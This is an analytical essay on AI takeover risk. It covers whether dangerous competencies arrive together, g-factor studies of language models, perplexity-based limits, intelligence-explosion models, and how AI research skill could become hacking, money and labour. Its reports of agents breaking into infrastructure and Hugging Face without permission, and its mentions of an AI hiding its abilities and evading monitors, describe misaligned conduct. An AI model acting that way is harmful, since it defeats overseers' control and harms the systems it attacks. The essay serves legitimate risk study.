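The two sides are making different comparisons. A general model could overtake the best human at everything on the list, as the risk argument's defenders expect, and still be worse at each item than some specialised AI. Specialised systems could keep such a model in check, as Hoel hopes, but only if the people defending against it control them. An attacker could also combine specialised systems, perhaps with a fairly ordinary program to manage them, so no single system would need to be near the best at everything. If the competencies arrive separately, one system is less likely to take over alone, but a team of systems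 still might. Those systems would need compatible goals or some way of sharing the gains, and Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments have paid much less attention to cases where AI systems must cooperate.

### Would a smaller disaster come first?

The fifth premise depends most on the competencies arriving together. If AI acquires all its dangerous competencies at about the same time, the first system able to cause a disaster may also be able to take over. People would then have no earlier failure to learn from. If the competencies arrive years apart, some systems will for a time be able to do only part of what a takeover requires. Some of these systems may try to seize power and fail, and criminals may use others to attack hospitals or banks.

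In the bullseye argument, failed attempts by AI systems are "warning shots". After each one, people would watch AI more closely, block the method used and spend more on safety, which would make the next attempt harder. An AI that understood the odds might still attempt a takeover too early because it expected a more powerful AI with different goals to overtake it soon. But a patient AI that was good at deception might hide its abilities until it had the ones it lacked, as in Bostrom's covert preparation phase.

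Warnings help only if people act on them. Suppose the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If people change nothing after each failure, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If they learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk stays below 19 per cent however many attempts follow.

People may learn less than this from a specialist's failure. After a disaster caused by hacking, governments would probably repair their networks and pay little attention to persuasion. They might also blame the criminals and do nothing about the AI. If AI becomes skilled at designing pathogens before it gains the other competencies, even the first disaster could kill millions of people. But people can take a warning from a model's abilities before any disaster, as Anthropic did when it limited access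 to Claude Mythos Preview.

Grace thinks that a long period with only a modest amount of advanced AI would probably prevent immediate extinction and improve people's chances of controlling a slower grab for power. So if competencies arrive years apart, the fifth premise fails as a general prediction. A takeover could still happen, but it would probably follow warnings that people had ignored or misunderstood.

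### Six competencies, each with an even chance

A calculation shows how much different versions of the argument depend on the competencies arriving together. Suppose that, by some future date, AI has a 50% chance of reaching the required level in each of six competencies. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. The competencies might be independent, so that reaching the level in one doesn't change the chance of reaching it in the others, or perfectly correlated, so that AI reaches it in all six or none.

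If a takeover needs all six and they are independent, its chance of becoming possible is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. Now suppose the six form three separate pairs and any one pair is enough. Each pair has a one-quarter chance of being complete, so the chance that at least one is complete is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent. If the six are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50 per cent in every case.

| What a takeover needs | Chance if independent | Chance if perfectly correlated |
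|---|---|---|
| All six competencies | 1.6% | 50% |
| Any one of three separate pairs | 58% | 50% |
| Any one of the six | 98% | 50% |

The risk argument depends heavily on AI gaining the competencies together if catastrophe requires all of them, but hardly at all if there are several routes to catastrophe that each require only a few. If any single competency is enough, correlation between the competencies even lowers the risk, because AI might then gain none of them.

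The routes in this example share no competencies, which is convenient but unrealistic. For instance, three of the four takeover scenarios on TakeOverBench require long-horizon planning. If there are three routes, and each needs planning and a different second competency, the chance that at least one is open is 1/2 × (1 − 1/8), or 44 per cent, assuming independence. This is still close to 50 per cent, but an inability to plan now blocks every route.

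The result for the pairs also depends on assuming that each competency has a 50 per cent chance. If the chance is only 10 per cent, independence gives about a 3 per cent chance of completing at least one of the three separate pairs and a one in a million chance of reaching all six competencies, compared with 10 per cent for both under perfect correlation. At such low probabilities, correlation matters even to an argument with several routes. If the chance is 90 per cent, independence gives 99 per cent for the pairs and 53 per cent for all six, compared with 90 per cent for both under perfect correlation. Separate arrival therefore offers less protection as AI becomes more likely to reach each competency, and may eventually only delay the danger.

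The two remaining factual questions are whether competencies are correlated and whether they are convertible, meaning that a system can use one to acquire others. Conversion could have as large an effect as correlation. If AI research is one of the six, and a system that has mastered it can reliably produce the other five in time, the chance of getting all six rises from 1.6 to 50 per cent, even if the competencies are otherwise independent.

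## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, even in subjects as different as French and music. Mental tests show the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold and summarize with the g factor. AI researchers have applied the same statistical methods to language models.

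### How factor analysis finds g

Suppose that four AI models take three tests and get these invented scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The rankings differ a little, but C and D score higher than A and B on every test. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average on each test is 50, so model A is 30 points below average in both maths and coding, and the product of those two differences is 900. Adding the products for all four models gives 900 + 100 + 300 + 300 = 1,600. The squared differences add up to 2,000 for each of the two tests, so the correlation between maths and coding is 1,600/2,000 = 0.80. Writing has a correlation of 0.74 with both maths and coding.

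Factor analysis tries to explain all the correlations by a factor that the tests share. After rescaling each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, it assumes that model *i*'s score on test *j* is

*zᵢⱼ* = *λⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *gᵢ* is the model's level on the shared factor, and *λⱼ*, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. *eᵢⱼ* covers everything specific to that model on that test. If the *eᵢⱼ* terms are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.894 for maths and coding and 0.825 for writing reproduce the three correlations. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in maths and in coding, 68 per cent in writing and 76 per cent overall.

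Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. It does not separate out the variation specific to each test, so it gives a higher figure for the same table, 84 per cent. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

Three tests are also too few to check whether a single factor explains the results, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations. With twelve tests, 12 loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, so a single factor may fit badly. When it does, researchers add more factors, including group factors that affect only some of the tests.

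### Does g have anything to do with AI?

In his debate with Aaronson, Pinker compared g to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but does not explain how cars move. He described g as an aggregate of many things that make a brain efficient, such as cortical thickness and the speed of neural transmission. Because g summarises only differences among people, it would vanish if everyone had the same abilities, even if they were all as clever as people are now.

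Pinker is right that human g does not carry over to machines. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. But researchers can test many AI systems on different tasks and see whether the scores are correlated. A general factor found this way would be no more a mechanism than horsepower is, though it could still help predict performance. Someone who knew that a new model was excellent at maths could then guess how well it would write software.

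### One factor or several

The early studies of language models disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which Burnell led before the Google DeepMind framework, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling, which covered tasks such as completing sentences. The comprehension factor also included factual knowledge, common sense and some deductive reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

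In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They had sorted the tests in advance into four abilities familiar from human psychology: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. But all of the tests loaded heavily on a general factor, and the only group factor combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

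The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement, because factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests cover. Psychologists took decades to develop a set of tests covering most of human intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a small number of underlying capabilities could account for the results of about 100 publicly available models. Results on simpler, non-agentic tests also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. This matters more for takeover than a correlation between two exams would, because agentic skill is one of the things a dangerous specialist might lack.

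The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Scores on eight benchmarks, or standard tests, were positively correlated in all 28 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.82. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, a single component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. This component depended most on tests of knowledge and difficult reasoning, such as graduate-level science questions and competition maths, and much less on HumanEval, which consists of short programming exercises. The study concludes that its G is a capacity to generalise across problems that draw on knowledge, and "not 'being good at everything.'"

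Programming is the skill in that set closest to hacking, so its weak link to the general component is interesting. The link may be weak only because many of the models scored close to the maximum on HumanEval, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores.

Removing the general component left two clusters. Models that were better at competition maths than their general level would suggest also tended to be better at the science questions. Programming and primary-school word problems were linked in a similar way. The leftover correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, as low as −0.80. Some negative values are unavoidable, because removing a component forces each model's weighted leftover scores to add up to zero, and the sample is only 19 models. Still, the clusters suggest that two models with the same general level can have rather different strengths.

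Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result in 2025. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the components in its benchmark data with those in random data of the same shape. One component was large, a second was borderline, and the others looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second were, in Epoch's words, "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" Epoch called this component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

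Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not be surprised that vision stands apart. They argue that making out objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of intelligence but has nothing obvious in common with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of "general intelligence" omits much of what people use their brains for, but including it requires deciding how much it counts.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. The small gap is good evidence that models that do well in one category tend to do well in others. But a correlation of 0.68 accounts for only about 46% of the variation in ranks (the square of 0.68). Some pairs also had only five models in common, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking would lower a perfect correlation to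 0.9.

Epoch AI uses these results to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that have taken several of them. The index is designed to produce a single ranking, so it would do so even if a second factor were important. It also agrees closely with most of the individual benchmarks, but some agreement is expected because it is calculated from them.

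### Uneven profiles

The strongest evidence against a single factor comes from tests that are easy for people but not for AI systems. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 proposal that measures AI against a well-educated adult, takes its ten abilities from a theory that psychologists built by factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability counts for 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Between the two models, the maths score rose from 4 points out of 10 to the full 10, while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero.

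A harness can partly make up for a model's poor memory, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the memory score of zero is a better measure of the model alone than of what someone could do with it. The result still shows that one ability can go from mediocre to excellent while another does not improve.

In 2025 METR used its measure of task length to compare domains. In most kinds of reasoning and programming, the best models could do tasks of about an hour or more. When they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the tasks they could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter. The length of the tasks models could do was growing at broadly similar rates in most domains.

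Those lengths are long out of date, but the pattern matters for whether abilities arrive together. If one ability is 64 times behind another and both double every four months, the weaker one needs six doublings, or two years, to reach the stronger one's current level. The two abilities rise together the whole time and would be almost perfectly correlated across models, but they would pass any given threshold two years apart.

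Gaps can also close much faster than this, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 showed. A weakness in a current model is therefore poor evidence that its successor will share it.

### What the correlations leave open

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. Suppose progress over time produces shared variation in two tests' scores, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each test also has independent variation with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation across all the models is then 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.80, even though it is zero among models released in the same month.

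*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests whether release date explains the correlations by subtracting a straight-line trend over time. All the correlations stayed positive, and the general component remained statistically significant, which is good reason to think that release date is not the whole explanation. But progress may not follow a straight line, and models released in the same month still differ in size, training data and budget.

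Any of these can raise many scores at once without a shared ability behind them, as when a developer uses one large budget to train many skills separately. Model size alone does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the number of parameters in a model accounted for only 25 per cent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what a company spends, and it does not reflect the quality of the data.

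Comparing finished models cannot show whether their abilities rise together because they depend on a shared underlying ability or because a larger training budget improves each one separately. Researchers could test this by training a model on one skill alone and measuring whether its other skills improve.

The studies also leave out most of the specialists. They compare language models, which companies build in much the same way and for much the same customers. Adding one specialist to the invented table, a fifth model that scores 100 in coding and 0 in maths, would lower the correlation between those two tests from 0.80 to −0.1. The high correlations therefore show that companies have mostly built generalists, but they provide little evidence about whether somebody who wanted a specialist could build one.

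Benchmarks are also a selected sample of tasks. Testers prefer tasks with answers a computer can mark, such as maths problems and multiple-choice questions. Political strategy is much harder to test. A factor that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in five academic and programming benchmarks may account for much less of the variance in persuasion. Epoch AI adds that developers can train specifically for high scores on certain benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

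Finally, a correlation does not show how high the scores are. If the writing scores in the invented table were 4, 2, 7 and 7 instead of 40, 20, 70 and 70, every correlation would be the same, but all four models would be very bad at writing. A general factor among language models is therefore compatible with AI that is superhuman at hacking and poor at persuasion, as long as the models that are better at hacking also tend to be better at persuasion. The calculation with six competencies depends on the chance that all six reach their required levels by the same date. That chance cannot be read from a correlation across models at a given time, though such a correlation makes very different dates somewhat less likely.

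### The dispute over a single yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal made it a practical question whether one number can stand for all of a model's abilities. Pachocki thinks that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that the more specialised methods used afterwards mainly harness it.

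A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e^L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.69. Lower is better.

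Pachocki wrote that perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but said he did not know what they would be and that developers might not be testing for them yet. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

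On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

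Davidmanheim (2026) raises a technical objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointing out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 and the one that divides it into 1,300 has 0.69. Boaz Barak and others replied that companies could easily adjust for this, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text.

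A developer might also make a model's predictions worse with little effect on what it can do. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it might still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures.

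The more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can greatly improve the model's reasoning and programming. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models became far more useful over that time, mostly because of work done after pretraining. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

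Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

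| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored below o1 and o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. He also worried that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, reinforcement learning.

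These figures suggest that perplexity is a poor measure of general capability, but it is still useful. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in their scores on the Epoch index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best reasoning models with published weights overall. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

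Both sides accept that a general score is informative, and they disagree mainly about when to measure it. But a company cannot tell from a single score which competencies a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Limiting the general score would still give some protection if nearly all dangerous competencies rose with it, but little against a model that reinforcement learning had made unusually good at one of them.

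Kaplan's alternative keeps a general capability score but no longer relies on it alone. As Faisal describes it, companies would track a score such as the Epoch index after all training was finished, test directly whether a model could evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. The last two are particular competencies, which Kaplan would track separately whatever the general score was. His list doesn't include persuasion or weapons design, so a company would need further tests for those.

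## Whether skill at AI research can produce the other competencies

Kaplan's list includes how much AI speeds up AI research. Skill at AI research harms nobody directly, but if a system could use it to become skilled at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, that one competency would be enough for a catastrophe.

### From Good's machine to "AI 2027"

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build still better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good's machine doesn't need to convert one skill into others because it starts out ahead of people at everything, but later versions of the argument assume much less initial capability.

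"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI passing through four stages in about a year. A superhuman coder does the programming for AI research as well as the best human programmers, but is faster and cheap enough to run as many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the mental work of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at this work than any person. Skill at AI research produces the other competencies only in the last step, to an artificial superintelligence, which is far better than people at every mental task.

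Each step requires more than skill. For example, a coder who is to become a researcher has to find out which ideas work, which means training models on expensive computers. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* argues that good judgement about experiments gets more out of a fixed supply of computing power. It quotes a claim from "AI 2027" that progress would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" without better choices of experiment.

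The next step, to a superintelligent researcher, takes time and data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a large training run can last three months or more, and that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In maths and programming, developers have got round the shortage of text by letting models learn from their own attempts, since a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research suits this method fairly well. The last step, to competence at everything, also requires learning subjects where feedback is slow or expensive, such as biology.

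Every step also depends on the company continuing to give the AI computers and authority. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the fall by moving computing power to other models, so the restriction did little to reduce total training. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

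### Does self-improvement meet growing friction?

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that self-improving systems are common and that none of them explodes. Better factory robots can build better robots, and a larger empire has more soldiers to expand with, but eventually another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or opponents react. Science was his main example. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, even though each new discovery takes more training and more specialised researchers.

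Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's reply that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways round bottlenecks. He points out that a nuclear explosion is a feedback loop too. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only 50 times. This concedes that bottlenecks would slow research a great deal, but the acceleration would still be huge. He blames the slow pace of recent science largely on human bureaucracy, but doesn't defend that claim in the reply.

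They disagree about the amount of friction, and examples of other feedback loops cannot settle that. Thorstad's more precise objection is that good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Chipmakers, for instance, came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule. But unlike a human workforce, an automated one can grow through its own discoveries. If it halves the computing power each copy needs, the same computers can run twice as many copies. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

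### A growth model with two outcomes

Chan and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed set of computers can run. Once AI does all the research,

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + λ − β).

Here *c* sets the initial pace, λ is how strongly extra researchers speed up progress, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rate is *cA*^(λ − β), so it rises with *A* if λ is greater than β. Economists often write this condition as *r* = λ/β > 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

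The table compares two cases. In both, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for recent software progress. The first case uses averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The second uses an estimate of *r* for computer chess, with β set to 1 for simplicity.

| | Speeds up | Dies out |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| *r* | 1.39 | 0.83 |
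| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 113% |
| Length of the ninth doubling | about 2 weeks | about 11.5 months |
| Time for nine doublings | about 17 months | about 68 months |
| Growth rate after nine doublings | 11 times the initial rate | a third of the initial rate |

Even when growth dies out, the software becomes 512 times better in less than six years. So Thorstad could be right that there will be no explosion, and people could still face much more capable AI before long. The estimates of *r* are also too uncertain to show which case is right, because in two of the three areas of AI research the 90 per cent range includes values below 1.

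The first case also cannot continue indefinitely, since *A* would reach infinity after about 19 months. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the "generation time", the time each trip round the feedback loop takes, to approach zero. If no doubling could take less than three months, nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

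### Can software progress alone sustain an explosion?

The model assumes that AI does all the research and that computing power for experiments is never short. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose research output is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *L* is research labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. If both are 1, output is 1. Raising *L* to 1,000 while *E* stays at 1 raises output only to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2. If labour can easily replace experiments, there is no such limit.

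The data do not yet show which is closer to the truth. According to Chan and colleagues, a software-only explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might improve such extrapolation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the simple model's assumption that AI does all the research. That model also treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, so enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining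 tasks. If only capability improves, developers spread the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and implies that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to people. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, which varied the inputs within the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for computing power for experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion.

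Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate is accurate and the whole gain came from those 16 points, productivity rose by a factor of only 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. On this rough calculation the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

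Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is driving its own improvement.

### How much AI research AI already does

If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, a shortage of computing power would be less likely to stop an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work in some situations.

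Models still do worse than people at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether they preferred the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers did. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts and 50 per cent for guessing. The human preferences could be wrong, since nobody had to carry out both proposals to see which was better.

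Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. Anthropic also reports results from a standard test in which a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

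Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weakest and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

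In another comparison, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than a human researcher in 64 per cent of 129 cases. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to make a poor choice, so the result does not mean that the model usually has better judgement. The test is more useful for comparing models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51 per cent.

Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight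 hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

It is harder to tell how much all this speeds up research. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, and the company expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to judge such effects.

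Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that about a fivefold gain would be enough. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of AI progress.

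These results place the leading systems between the first two stages of "AI 2027". The systems write most of the code and sometimes judge research ideas better than experts, but they don't yet do all the work of a research team. GPT-6, for example, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete.

### From AI research to the other skills

An explosion in AI research might not produce the other competencies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities affect whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

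Such progress might also stop early. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. A shortage of suitable data may also prevent better algorithms from continuing to improve other skills.

Hanson gives a reason to expect such a shortage. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argues that ability is mostly many separate pieces of knowledge, so no single insight can supply them all. An AI that does AI research might find a much better way to train models, but its successor would still have to learn how banks detect fraud and how ministers win arguments. Hanson therefore expects progress to come from many organisations that each add a few pieces, and doubts that one project could suddenly overtake the rest.

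Language models support part of Hanson's view, since they learn from a vast amount of other people's knowledge. But they also show that one training method can teach a model many pieces of that knowledge at once. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small improvements, which AI is now good at making. A million automated researchers could divide up the missing skills and build training exercises for each. If Hanson is right, AI would take longer to turn research skill into the other competencies, and people would have more chances to notice, but it could still happen.

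Kelly objects that intelligence alone cannot produce knowledge that nobody has yet. On The Technium, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the answer depends on experiments that produce contradictory data and lead to further experiments. Pinker makes much the same point about physics.

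The objection is weak against AI research, where most experiments run on computers. It is stronger against the final step of "AI 2027". There it applies less to hacking, which AI can practise on copies of real software, than to weapons, which have to work in the physical world. Persuasion is in between, since an AI company could test it on users but would have to wait to find out whether they had really changed their minds. Skill at AI research would probably produce uneven abilities at first, with hacking well ahead of weapons design.

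Even so, the delay might be short if automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system looking for better benchmark scores could discover such a method, which would improve learning in general. The system's successors would still need some experience of each subject, but much less than current models do.

### Hacking into money, and money into labour

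The other conversions depend more on people outside the AI company. A hacker who breaks into a bank gets no money until another bank accepts the transfer. In 2016 hackers tried to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank, but banks stopped most of the transfers and the hackers got about $81 million. Even that is a large sum, so an AI system would not have to succeed often, but it would also have to spend the money without anyone freezing it.

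Money can buy labour only if people agree to do the work, though they don't have to know who is paying them. An AI could hire programmers through a front company, but hiring an army or a team of weapons scientists without attracting attention would be harder. Buying computing power on a large scale also requires the cooperation of chipmakers, electricity companies and local governments. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

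Hacking can sometimes provide resources directly, without anyone having to accept a payment or agree to help. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking separate security tests got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and obtained private information. A system that took over computers this way could run more copies of itself, but only until the owners noticed and shut the machines down. An AI that does research inside a company has a much easier start, because the company already supplies the computers and wants it to build a more capable successor.

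## How far AI has come in each of the other competencies

AI systems that already had the other five competencies at a dangerous level would not need to use skill at AI research to develop them. Bostrom says a system has a superpower in technology research or economic productivity only if it outdoes the rest of civilisation combined. In the other three, it only has to outclass its rivals, its targets or computer security experts. Few tests come near either standard, because most compare a model with one professional at a time or with an older model.

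### Strategizing

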